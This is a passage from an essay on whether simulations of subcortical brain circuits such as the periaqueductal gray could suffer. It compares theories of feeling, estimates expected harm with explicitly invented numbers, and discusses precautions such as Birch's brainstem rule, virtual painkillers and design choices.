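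Present simulations also tend to omit slow chemical signals. Whether an omission makes suffering less likely depends on what is missing. The periaqueductal gray (PAG) helps relieve pain partly through the brain's own opioids. If a model with the circuits for distress but without the opioids could feel at all, it might be worse off than the living tissue.

### A PAG that cannot escape

Suppose that a laboratory copies the PAG of an adult mouse in fine detail, including its slow chemistry. The model has no senses, muscles or other brain areas. Kevin Keay and Richard Bandler associated the PAG's ventrolateral column with threats an animal can't escape, such as deep pain or heavy blood loss. The laboratory gives the model the input that such a threat would produce and maintains it for a simulated hour. The table shows the most natural reading of each theory.

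| Theory | Would the model suffer? |
|---|---|
| Panksepp | Possibly, but it has only part of the emotional circuit |
| Merker | Probably not, because it has no objects or movements to choose between |
| Solms | Uncertain, because it can register a need but can't try to meet it |
| Damasio | Probably not, because it has no living body |
| Seth | Probably not, because it isn't alive |
| Global workspace and higher-order theories | No, because nothing broadcasts or represents the threat |
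| Integrated information theory | Little or not at all on an ordinary computer |

Solms's position is the hardest to interpret. In the podcast he says the feeling of fear is the PAG prioritising fear over other needs, such as thirst. A model that receives signals of both thirst and threat, and prioritises the threat, seems to fit that description. But he also thinks feeling tracks whether an action is working, and this model can't act. He could say that its confidence has fallen as low as possible and stays there, which would be despair, or that it has no plans to be confident about and so feels nothing. His theory isn't stated exactly enough to show which answer follows from it.

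How the laboratory holds the state also matters. It could supply constant input and let the simulated cells keep one another active, or it could record their activity once and then force every cell to repeat the recording, whatever its neighbours do. The two runs could contain identical activity. But many functionalists think a computation depends partly on what a system would have done with different inputs, and the forced cells would have done the same thing whatever the input. On that view, the replay is closer to a recording of a PAG than to a working one. Campero and colleagues discuss the opposite intuition, that experience depends only on what actually happens. If that is right, there is no obvious reason to treat the two runs differently.

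The lack of muscles is little reason to think a simulated PAG can't suffer. Surgical patients given a muscle relaxant but too little anaesthetic sometimes wake in pain and can't move. Their stillness hides the pain from the surgeon without reducing it. If the simulated PAG could suffer while connected to muscles, disconnecting them would not by itself stop the suffering.

However, disconnecting the muscles may also stop the model from receiving feedback about the results of its actions. On Merker's and Solms's theories, that could remove something feeling depends on. If a builder blocked only the visible movements and still sent the model signals that each attempt to escape had failed, the behaviour would be hidden but the feedback loop would remain. The risk would then be about as high as if the model had a moving body.

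Behaviour would be a poor guide to this state even in a complete virtual mouse. Stimulating the ventrolateral column makes living rodents passive, so a faithful virtual mouse would also become still, and someone watching could easily think it was resting.

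## Comparing the welfare risk of subcortical and cortical simulations

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a simulation suffers, so a laboratory has to judge the risk partly from theories of feeling, and which simulations raise concern depends on the theory. Biologists who grow brain organoids already face this problem with living tissue.

Birch points out that most organoids are clusters of cortical cells with no connection to a working brainstem, so they worry cortex-centred theorists more than midbrain theorists, the reverse of the usual pattern with animals. In an experiment Birch describes, Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded bursts of synchronised activity that became stronger and more frequent. Software trained only on the EEGs of premature babies could estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. This shows that cortical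 tissue can develop some of the brain's electrical patterns by itself, though it doesn't make an organoid equivalent to a baby's brain.

Simulations so far resemble the organoids. The most detailed large one models a mouse's cortex but not its brainstem, so cortex-centred theorists have more reason to worry about it than Merker or Solms do. Merker and Solms would have more reason than the cortex-centred theorists to worry about a detailed model of the midbrain and hypothalamus. A laboratory that is unsure which theory is right needs a way to compare the welfare risks of the two kinds of model.

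### Adding up the risk

One way is to estimate expected harm, the amount of suffering a simulation would cause on average given how likely each possibility is:

$$E = \sum_i P(T_i)\; P(X \mid T_i, D)\; P(D \mid T_i)\; P(B \mid X, T_i)\; I\, t\, N$$

- $T_i$ is a theory of where feeling arises, and $P(T_i)$ is one's credence in it, meaning how likely one thinks it is.
- $D$ is the claim that software can have experiences, and $P(D \mid T_i)$ is its probability if the theory is true.
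- $X$ means that this fragment has experiences of some kind. Its probability assumes that the theory and $D$ are both true.
- $B$ means that those experiences are bad.
- $I$ is how intense they are, $t$ is how long they last, and $N$ is the number of copies.

The chance that software can feel appears separately for each theory because many people who favour subcortical theories tie feeling to a living body.

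The example below illustrates the method with invented numbers. It compares a model of a mouse's midbrain and hypothalamus with a model of a sheet of visual cortex that has no arousal input.

| Input | Midbrain model | Cortical sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the theories on which it might feel | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance that it has experiences, if those theories are right and software can have them | 0.3 | 0.1 |
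| Chance that software can have experiences, if those theories are right | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of any experience (product of the above) | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Chance that the experiences are bad | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of suffering | 0.009 | 0.003 |

The remaining 0.2 of credence goes to views on which neither fragment feels anything, such as Penfield and Jasper's proposal that experience needs cortex and brainstem together.

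With these numbers, the cortical sheet is more likely to have some experience, but the midbrain model is three times as likely to suffer because it contains circuits for threats and bodily needs, while the sheet only processes images. If the intensity and duration of suffering and the number of copies are the same, the midbrain model also has three times the expected harm.

### When the two risks are equal

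A reader who finds subcortical theories less plausible can work out how far their credence would have to fall before the order changed. Let $p$ be the credence in subcortical theories, and let cortex-centred theories have the rest of the 0.8 that the two share. The risks are equal when

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times p = 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times (0.8 - p)$$

$$0.045p = 0.004 - 0.005p, \qquad p = 0.08$$

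Anyone who accepts the other inputs and gives subcortical theories more than an 8 percent chance of being true should therefore worry more about the midbrain model than the cortical one. If all experiences mattered equally, whether or not they felt bad, that threshold would rise to about 29 percent.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Value that makes the risks equal |
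|---|---|---|
| Credence in subcortical theories | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Chance that the midbrain model has experiences | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that software can have experiences, on subcortical theories | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the midbrain model's experiences are bad | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the sheet has experiences | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that software can have experiences, on cortex-centred theories | 0.5 | None |
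| Chance that the sheet's experiences are bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Even a cortex-centred theorist who is certain that software can have experiences would only double the estimate of the sheet's risk, to 0.006. Most of the other changes needed to make the sheet the greater risk are fairly small. Someone who agrees with Damasio that feeling requires a living body could easily put the chance of feeling in software below 0.1. They would then rank the sheet as the greater risk, though they would think both risks very low.

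### Experience without anything good or bad

The cortical sheet's risk is low partly because it has no arousal input. The best evidence for a low estimate is the sleep-like EEG that Colombo and colleagues recorded from surgically isolated cortex in awake children. Bauer and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They scanned two patients before and after this surgery and found that the default-mode network had split in two, with each hemisphere keeping a recognisable part of its old pattern.

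Builders could accidentally remove this protection. For example, the human-scale model from China feeds its simulated cortex random background activity, and nobody knows whether that could substitute for brainstem arousal. If a good substitute raised the chance that the sheet has experiences from 0.1 to 0.5, its chance of suffering would rise to 0.015, which is higher than the midbrain model's.

A simulated visual cortex may also pose less welfare risk because its experiences, if it has any, may lack valence, meaning that they feel neither good nor bad. In *The welfare of brain organoids*, Browning and Veit (2023) take seriously the possibility that tissue could have sensory experiences without valence. They suggest three kinds of evidence that an organoid with experiences also has valence: the pathways that produce pleasure or distress in human brains, an ability to learn from reward and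 punishment, and transmitters such as dopamine and serotonin. The transmitters are weak evidence by themselves because they have several functions, but their absence would count against valence.

A sheet of visual cortex lacks the pathways, and it can't learn if its synapses are fixed. But a simulation of the whole cortex includes the insula and the anterior cingulate, which affect how unpleasant pain is in living people. If including these regions raised the chance of bad experiences to 0.3, and the builders also supplied arousal, the chance of suffering would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, five times that of the midbrain model. The relative risk of cortical and subcortical simulations therefore depends heavily on which part of the cortex the builders choose and what they connect to it.

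The midbrain model's figure of 0.5 is uncertain too. Browning and Veit doubt that an organoid could feel hunger without signals from a gut, but they add that activity in pain pathways might resemble the phantom pain people feel in a missing limb. A midbrain model without a body might likewise feel pain without an injury.

Experience may also matter morally even if it never feels good or bad. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who see, think and pursue goals but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour of driving. He also asks how much people with a very narrow range of feeling matter. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if losing the last bit of feeling removed nearly all of a being's moral importance.

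This is a good argument about Vulcans, but it depends mostly on their goals and projects, which a sheet of visual cortex lacks. It also concerns killing more than suffering. If Chalmers is right, deleting a conscious cortical simulation might be wrong even though running it never caused pain, and the expected-harm formula omits that kind of wrong.

The formula also excludes harm to systems that experience nothing. Some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought a computer could have welfare without experience, while others said experience is almost certainly necessary. If the first group is right, a midbrain model that persistently tried to escape could be badly off without feeling anything.

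### Whether more neurons mean more suffering

So far the comparison has assumed that both simulations would suffer equally intensely. Some writers on animal welfare use neuron counts to decide how much weight to give a creature's welfare. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so on the simplest version of this rule a human's pain counts about 390 times as much.

The rule would reverse the ranking in the example. Suppose that the cortical sheet has 10 million neurons and the simplified midbrain model has 100,000. If suffering is proportional to the number of neurons, the sheet's expected harm is about 33 times that of the midbrain model. If suffering grows only with the square root of that number, the sheet's expected harm is still about three times as large. The sheet has the greater expected harm under any rule that assigns more than three times as much suffering to 100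 times as many neurons.

Brain research gives little support to such rules. Adam Shriver notes in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight* that people with a thicker touch cortex tend to be more sensitive to heat and cold pain, but that chronic pain usually goes with a loss of volume in pain-related areas. Pain also doesn't simply increase activity across the brain. In 2013, Wager and colleagues trained software to recognise pain from brain scans with over 90 percent accuracy, and it had to use places where activity fell during pain as well as places where it rose.

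Shriver also imagines replacing one connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. This gives the network 62.5 percent more neurons, but it still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. It is hard to believe that it could suffer 62.5 percent more as a result. Shriver concedes that living brains tend to prune redundant cells, which makes the example unrealistic for animals, but a programmer could add such a chain to software in minutes.

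If neurons count at all, it may be only those in circuits that produce good or bad feelings, in which case most of the sheet's 10 million neurons would not count. Brian Tomasik has suggested that the proportion of active neurons matters more than the number. A PAG model receiving threat signals might have most of its cells active at once, so its distress could be extreme if he is right.

More neurons could make an experience richer, such as by letting someone distinguish more flavours in a blueberry. But richer experience doesn't always mean worse suffering. People can make pain easier to bear by telling themselves that it will soon be over, and a midbrain without a cortex presumably can't do that. Rethink Priorities, the organisation that published Shriver's report, recommends using neuron counts only as one measure among several. Neuron counts deserve very little weight when comparing a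 midbrain with a visual cortex, because the neurons in each do such different things.

Even if the midbrain model's suffering were just as intense, it might matter less. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes Shelly Kagan's view that the weight given to an interest in avoiding suffering should depend on the psychological abilities of whoever has it. A midbrain model would have few such abilities. But most people don't think a baby's pain matters less because the baby can't reason, and it would be odd to apply a harsher standard to software.

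### Cheap copies

Anyone with a working simulation can easily copy it, so the total risk depends on how many copies run. In the example, the cortical sheet would be the greater risk if more than three copies of it ran for every copy of the midbrain model. But midbrain models need less computing power. If a computer that can run one sheet of 10 million neurons can run 100 midbrain models of 100,000 neurons each, then filling it with midbrain models gives 300 times the expected harm of running the sheet. If suffering were instead proportional to the number of neurons, the smaller size of each midbrain model would exactly offset the extra copies, and the ratio would return to three.

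Speed matters in the same way. The simulated mouse cortex ran much more slowly than a living one, while a small model might run faster than a living brain. Simulated time is probably the better measure of how long an experience lasts, because slowing the computer doesn't change the sequence of events inside the simulation.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and personality. Two of its conclusions probably also apply to brain simulations. First, computing power is unlikely to be the main limit, so numbers will depend on what people want the systems for. Second, the average forecast depends heavily on unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that researchers will run 1,000 copies of a midbrain model, and a 1 percent chance that a drug company will run 10 million to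 screen treatments for panic. The expected number is about 101,000, and the drug company scenario accounts for 99 percent of it.

Whether exact copies add to the suffering is a philosophical question. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. *The ethics of copying conscious states* sets out the opposite view, that copies cannot matter because there is no well-defined number of them. Bostrom himself gives this view some support, arguing that a computer with unreliable or partly parallel components could in some sense produce a fractional number of experiences. But a vague number can still matter. An overcast day differs from a day with a single cloud, even though nobody can say exactly how many clouds are in the sky. The dispute affects only exact repeats, so it would not apply to a company testing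 different drugs, which would give each copy different inputs.

Copying a simulation increases the amount of possible suffering but not the chance that any occurs. If the copies are alike, either all of them can suffer or none can. A million runs of the midbrain model would have a 99.1 percent chance of producing no suffering and a 0.9 percent chance of producing a million cases of it. People who especially want to avoid disasters should find this worse than a million independent risks of the same size.

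### Acting on invented numbers

Calculations like these can make guesses look like measurements. The example has eight inputs, four for each simulation. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two risks will typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. The midbrain model would then be the greater risk only about 71 percent of the time, so a threefold difference does not settle which simulation is riskier. But a laboratory that refuses to use numbers still has to decide which simulation to worry about, and working out which input values would reverse the ranking at least shows which disagreements matter. For the cortical sheet, disagreements about arousal and valence matter more than disagreements about whether software can feel.

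Another objection is that tiny probabilities can take over the calculation when the numbers at stake are huge. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, show how this happens. They consider the idea that a brain contains many conscious parts besides the person who speaks for it. The argument for it has two premises: some parts of a brain would be conscious if they worked alone, and such parts stay conscious inside a larger conscious system. Suppose that someone gives each premise a 5 percent chance, and then a further 5 percent chance to the idea that the whole brain divides into conscious parts of 10,000 neurons. A human brain has enough neurons for 8.6 million of these, so the expected number of conscious subjects in one head is

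$$1 + 0.05^3 \times 8{,}600{,}000 = 1{,}076$$

Three claims that this person thinks almost certainly false now outweigh the one subject they are sure about.

Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the possibility that parts of a brain are hidden conscious subjects. These subjects' experiences might be neither good nor bad. Even if they were good or bad, people might be unable to tell whether an action made them better or worse, in which case the possible benefits and harms would cancel out. The views that make hidden subjects likely would also make consciousness likely in tiny animals such as ants, of which there are about 20 quadrillion.

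The cancelling argument applies quite well to a sheet of visual cortex, since nobody knows which patterns of input it would find unpleasant, if any. It applies poorly to a midbrain model, because animals work to switch off stimulation of the dorsal PAG and patients describe the stimulation as terror. If the model feels anything under similar input, we have good reason to think the feeling is bad.

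Birch excludes remote possibilities because, he argues, too many theories have a very low probability, and their practical implications vary so much that they would derail any discussion. But subcortical theories are among the five positions he thinks worth taking seriously. The 0.9 percent in the example comes from multiplying several moderate probabilities, not from assigning 0.9 percent to a baseless theory.

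Risks of about this size can matter in ordinary ethics. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that even a 1 percent chance that whole brain emulations have moral interests makes the expected harm of mistreating them enormous. It adds that one can think imposing such a risk needs a justification without letting expected value decide everything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an action with a 10 percent chance of harming somebody who may not exist, and judges that chance too high. A fragment could presumably lose less than a whole emulated person, so the justification for running a fragment needn't be as strong.

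Researchers will sometimes justify a simulation as a replacement for an animal experiment. Birch warns that too much caution about organoids could undermine their promise as replacements for animals, and simulations have the same promise. If a mouse has a 90 percent chance of suffering in an experiment, the midbrain model has a 0.9 percent chance, and any suffering would be equally intense and last equally long, a laboratory could run the model up to 100 times in place of each mouse without increasing expected suffering.

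## Precautions for emulating subcortical circuits

A laboratory can reduce the risk of suffering before it runs a simulation by choosing which circuits to build and what input to give them. It first has to decide which simulations need precautions. A test that Birch proposed for brain organoids might be adapted to software.

### The brainstem rule

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. Calling something a candidate is partly a value judgement, because evidence alone does not settle when ignoring a risk becomes irresponsible. Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to risk making a candidate suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

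A brain-dead patient is not a candidate for sentience, because none of Birch's five positions allows sentience in a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working. The brainstem rule builds on this agreement by making an organoid a candidate if it has a working brainstem, including the midbrain, "that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles". An artificial equivalent also counts, and size does not matter. Birch reasons that sleep-wake cycles would be an outward sign of the mechanisms that Merker, Panksepp and Solms think are enough for feeling. Meeting the rule does not prove sentience, and an organoid that fails it may still be a candidate on other grounds.

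Birch's examples of artificial equivalents are devices that regulate living tissue, such as a future implant for someone whose brainstem has failed. Applying the rule to a simulation with no living tissue adds the assumption that software can feel. That assumption is disputed, but a system needs only a realistic possibility of sentience to be a candidate.

### Four simulations under the rule

| Simulation | Does it meet the rule? | Is it a good candidate? |
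|---|---|---|
| Two-population sleep-wake model | Only on a loose reading | No |
| PAG model without arousal | No | A weak one, mainly on Panksepp's theory |
| Cortical sheet with artificial arousal | Yes, if the arousal rises and falls in cycles | Doubtful, because its experiences may lack valence |
| Full midbrain in a simulated body | Yes, if it includes enough of the arousal system | Yes |

The sleep-wake model has cycles but no other circuits to arouse. Cycles are useful evidence in an organoid because tissue that produces them probably contains much of a real brainstem. They are weaker evidence in a simulation, because a programmer can write the cycle without the rest of the brainstem. It also isn't obvious what would count as sleep in an artificial agent, a question Levin and colleagues discuss in their podcast.

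The PAG model fails the rule because it has no arousal system. Solms would probably expect little feeling in it, since he thinks feeling requires both the arousal system and the PAG. If the builders add a constant signal that keeps the model awake, it still fails because it has no sleep-wake cycle, yet people kept awake for days still feel pain. A ten-second run of a complete brainstem would also be too short to show a cycle. The rule is too narrow for these cases, and a laboratory could easily mistake failing it for proof that an emulation poses no welfare risk.

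Giving the cortical sheet a signal that rises and falls each day would satisfy the rule, but Merker, Panksepp and Solms would find no needs or threats in the sheet. Cortex-centred theorists have more reason for concern. However, nobody knows which inputs would be unpleasant for the sheet, so the evidence may not meet Birch's second condition.

An emulated midbrain in a simulated body is the clearest case for precautions. A midbrain alone lacks much of the arousal system, including the locus coeruleus and the orexin cells. To make it wake and sleep, builders would have to add such structures, and the emulation would then have most of what Merker's theory requires for consciousness. Builders can also use reports from patients whose periaqueductal gray (PAG) was stimulated to identify inputs to avoid.

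A better rule for software would require precautions when a simulation contains working versions of the circuits that are sufficient for feeling according to a credible theory, and something activates them. Sleep-wake cycles would be irrelevant. This rule would require precautions for the permanently awake midbrain but not for the sleep switch.

Birch suggests two responses to an organoid that is a sentience candidate. One is to ban that type of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely. The other is licensing modelled on the UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, with a review board that weighs harms against benefits and asks whether a system less likely to be sentient would do. The Act protects living vertebrates and cephalopods, so it doesn't cover a simulated mouse. Licensing seems the better starting point for midbrain models, because a ban could push researchers back to experiments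 on animals that almost certainly suffer.

### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. For example, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, they should consider it cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

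The principle is harder to apply to a fragment, because nobody knows what mental properties a living PAG has by itself. For fragments, it mainly rules out the excuse that a model cannot matter because it is only software. The principle gives little guidance on programs that copy no particular brain, such as Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, which has also worried Sandberg. CyberChild is a simulated infant with only about 21 neurons in each brain region.

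In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. He thinks virtual painkillers might be much better than real ones, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. Morphine acts throughout the body and can slow breathing, while a programmer can limit changes to selected cells. However, which cells to change depends on the theory of suffering being used.

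| Theory | What the painkiller must silence |
|---|---|
| Panksepp | The circuits for distress in the hypothalamus and PAG |
| Merker | Injury signals that compete for control in the midbrain |
| Solms | The PAG's response to the unmet need, or the arousal system that makes it felt |
| Damasio | Maps of the injured body in the brainstem |
| Craig | The insula |
| Global workspace | The signals that carry pain into the frontal and parietal network |
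| Higher-order theories | The prefrontal activity that represents the pain |
| Posterior hot zone | The parietal touch areas |

On Solms's theory, blocking a simulated animal's pain might not be enough to prevent suffering, because hunger or suffocation could then take priority in the PAG and be felt instead. The animal would therefore need a comfortable simulated body as well as a painkiller.

If a subcortical theory is right, blocking the cortex's pain areas could leave the suffering intact and remove some of its outward signs. It might even make the suffering worse. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (2021), Solms claims that feeling increases after the complete destruction of the insula or prefrontal cortex. That claim relies on a small number of patients, but it fits Roger's sometimes excessive reactions to pain and the rage of cats without a cortex. A laboratory shouldn't assume that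 blocking the cortex's pain areas can do no harm.

Silencing the PAG in a larger simulation might send more pain signals to the cortex, because the PAG helps to dampen these signals lower in the nervous system. It would be safer to block injury signals before the pathways divide, as a dentist's injection does. Every theory in the table implies that this would prevent pain from an injury. It would not prevent distress that arises inside the simulation, which could resemble phantom pain, or distress that experimenters cause by stimulating the PAG directly.

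Monitoring could catch only some of these cases. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a hypothetical company that trains Emma, an emulated person, and prevents her from entering brain states known to accompany human pain. Her training could produce states far outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists might not recognise. The company would also have more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself. A PAG model with inaccurate chemistry could similarly enter a state that no living PAG has been in.

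### Design choices and their costs

Builders can also try to make distress less likely from the start. *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, by Benitez, Pennartz and Senn, proposes turning down or preventing negative states such as pain in artificial agents. Someone copying a brain has less freedom to do this, because each change makes the copy less accurate.

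| Choice | Main scientific cost |
|---|---|
| Build the cortex first | Delays work on emotion, sleep and bodily needs |
| Keep arousal off | Shows how the circuits behave in deep sleep, not in waking life |
| Leave out threat and pain circuits | Distorts the circuits that remain, and rules out tests of drugs for pain or panic |
| Hold those circuits at rest | Shows nothing about how they respond to danger |
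| Keep runs short | Misses slow chemistry, learning and lasting moods |
| Store no distress states | Makes exact comparisons between treatments harder |

Building the cortex first is cautious only if subcortical theories of feeling are right. A more broadly acceptable order would begin with parts that are not sufficient for feeling under any of Birch's five positions, such as the retina, the cerebellum and the breathing circuit of the medulla. A sheet of visual cortex without arousal could come next, followed by single midbrain circuits with resting inputs. Joining the midbrain to the hypothalamus and arousal system should come late, because the combination is a much stronger candidate for feeling than its parts. Adding arousal to a whole simulated cortex should also come late.

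Keeping arousal off is the most widely protective choice, since both kinds of theory expect consciousness in a human brain to depend on arousal. Builders would have to silence the acetylcholine cells as well as the other arousal cells, or the model might enter a state like REM sleep, when people have nightmares. Even deep sleep doesn't guarantee the absence of consciousness, because people sometimes report experiences from it.

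Threat and pain circuits are hard to leave out without disrupting other emotion circuits, since all seven of Panksepp's systems pass through the periaqueductal gray (PAG). Builders could instead keep the circuits intact and hold them at rest. They would need to supply input recorded from an animal that was warm, fed and undisturbed, because an emulation without blood pressure signals could respond as if it were losing blood. They would also need to keep the inhibitory cells of the dorsal PAG firing, because these cells suppress escape.

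Short runs prevent distress from building up, but they can also hide the process under study. The aggression signal in the mouse hypothalamus decays with a time constant of about 100 seconds. In a one-second run with no further input, it would fall by

$$1 - e^{-1/100} \approx 1\%$$

A researcher could not easily tell whether the model was calming down normally or stuck. A laboratory also needs to limit both the length of each run and the total simulated time, because 3,600 one-second runs add up to an hour.

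Refusing to store distress states can increase the time a model spends under threat or in panic. Suppose that a model takes 60 seconds of threat to reach a panic-like state, and a laboratory wants to test 50 drugs for 10 seconds each. If the laboratory saves the state once and starts every test from there, the total is 560 seconds. If it has to recreate the state for each test, the total is 3,500 seconds. Deleting the file doesn't make the state unrecoverable, because a deterministic program with the same settings and inputs will reach it again. Restricting access to the file and deleting it after the study would usually be better than never saving it.

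### Decerebrate animals and clones without a cortex

Britain's 1986 Act on animal experiments already regulates decerebration, even though it lists the operation among the procedures for making an animal insentient. When reviewers judge whether an experiment might cause pain, they must disregard that the animal will be decerebrate. Researchers therefore can't avoid review by decerebrating the animal first, though they may be allowed to continue without anaesthetic after the surgery.

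A board could review simulations in the same way, first considering what the model might feel without its safeguards and then deciding whether the safeguards justify running it. The law is less helpful on which parts of the brain matter, because it treats decerebration as a single category. On Merker's theory, a cut above the midbrain spares much more of what could support feeling than a cut below it.

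A reported plan for human clones depends even more heavily on one view of the brain. MIT Technology Review reported that the start-up R3 Bio had pitched "brainless clones" as sources of organs or replacement bodies. Slashdot's *Startup Pitches 'Brainless Clones' To Serve the Role of Backup Human Bodies* quotes the report's description of a baby with "only enough of a brain structure to be alive". The company publicly says it is making non-sentient animal "organ sacks" to replace animal testing. It calls any allegation that it intends to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*.

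dev.ua reports that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, showed people scans of children born without much of their cortex as proof that a body can live with almost no brain. Merker cites children with the same condition as evidence that people can feel without a cortex. Whatever the company intends, such clones would be incapable of suffering only if cortex-centred theories are right, or if their makers removed much more than the cortex.

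Scientific American notes that nobody outside the project knows how much brain the clones would have. A body that could largely sustain itself might keep much of the system that Merker considers conscious. Removing the midbrain and hypothalamus would reduce that risk, but doctors would then have to replace more functions. Builders of simulations can leave those structures out more easily, because a program doesn't need them to keep running. The clones would be a greater concern than the same structures in software, because they would be living tissue and their capacity to feel would not depend on functionalism being true.

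### What Solms would do with a conscious machine

Solms considers building an artificial consciousness the ultimate test of his theory, but he urges "extreme caution" and says people must accept collective responsibility for the consequences. In *The imminence of artificial consciousness*, a review of Solms's book *The Hidden Spring*, Wood (2021) describes the dangers raised in the book's closing sections, including conscious slaves and machines in greater pain than any previous being has felt. Solms doubts that a global moratorium would work because too many people in universities and industry want to pursue the research.

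According to a reader's comment on the online essay *We probably shouldn't solve consciousness*, his plan is to switch the machine off, patent the method for making it and assign the patent to a nonprofit organisation. He would then invite scientists, philosophers and others to a symposium on whether, when and under what conditions to switch it on again.

Switching the machine off would limit any suffering, but the plan requires Solms to recognise consciousness when it appears. Solms and colleagues are still asking other researchers to agree on how to test their agent. But if mechanism matters more than behaviour, as they argue, the agent might feel something from its first run, before it had passed any test. The review should therefore happen before that run. In their article, they describe the agent's mistakes as registering in "distressing feelings", but they don't say what they would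 do if they became convinced that it was conscious.

The patent offers limited protection. Patents expire, apply only in the countries that grant them and require the inventor to disclose how the invention works. The nonprofit could take a company to court, but it couldn't easily stop a secret experiment. Solms defends publishing his ideas by arguing that somebody else would have worked them out anyway. If he is right, somebody else could also develop a method that the patent doesn't cover.

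Solms's theory suggests a simpler precaution. If even a slight departure from an agent's preferred state is enough to make it feel something, he and his colleagues could test the agent with mild needs that it can quickly satisfy. They would learn less about how agents cope with severe need, the subject of the foraging experiment in which thousands of runs ended in death.
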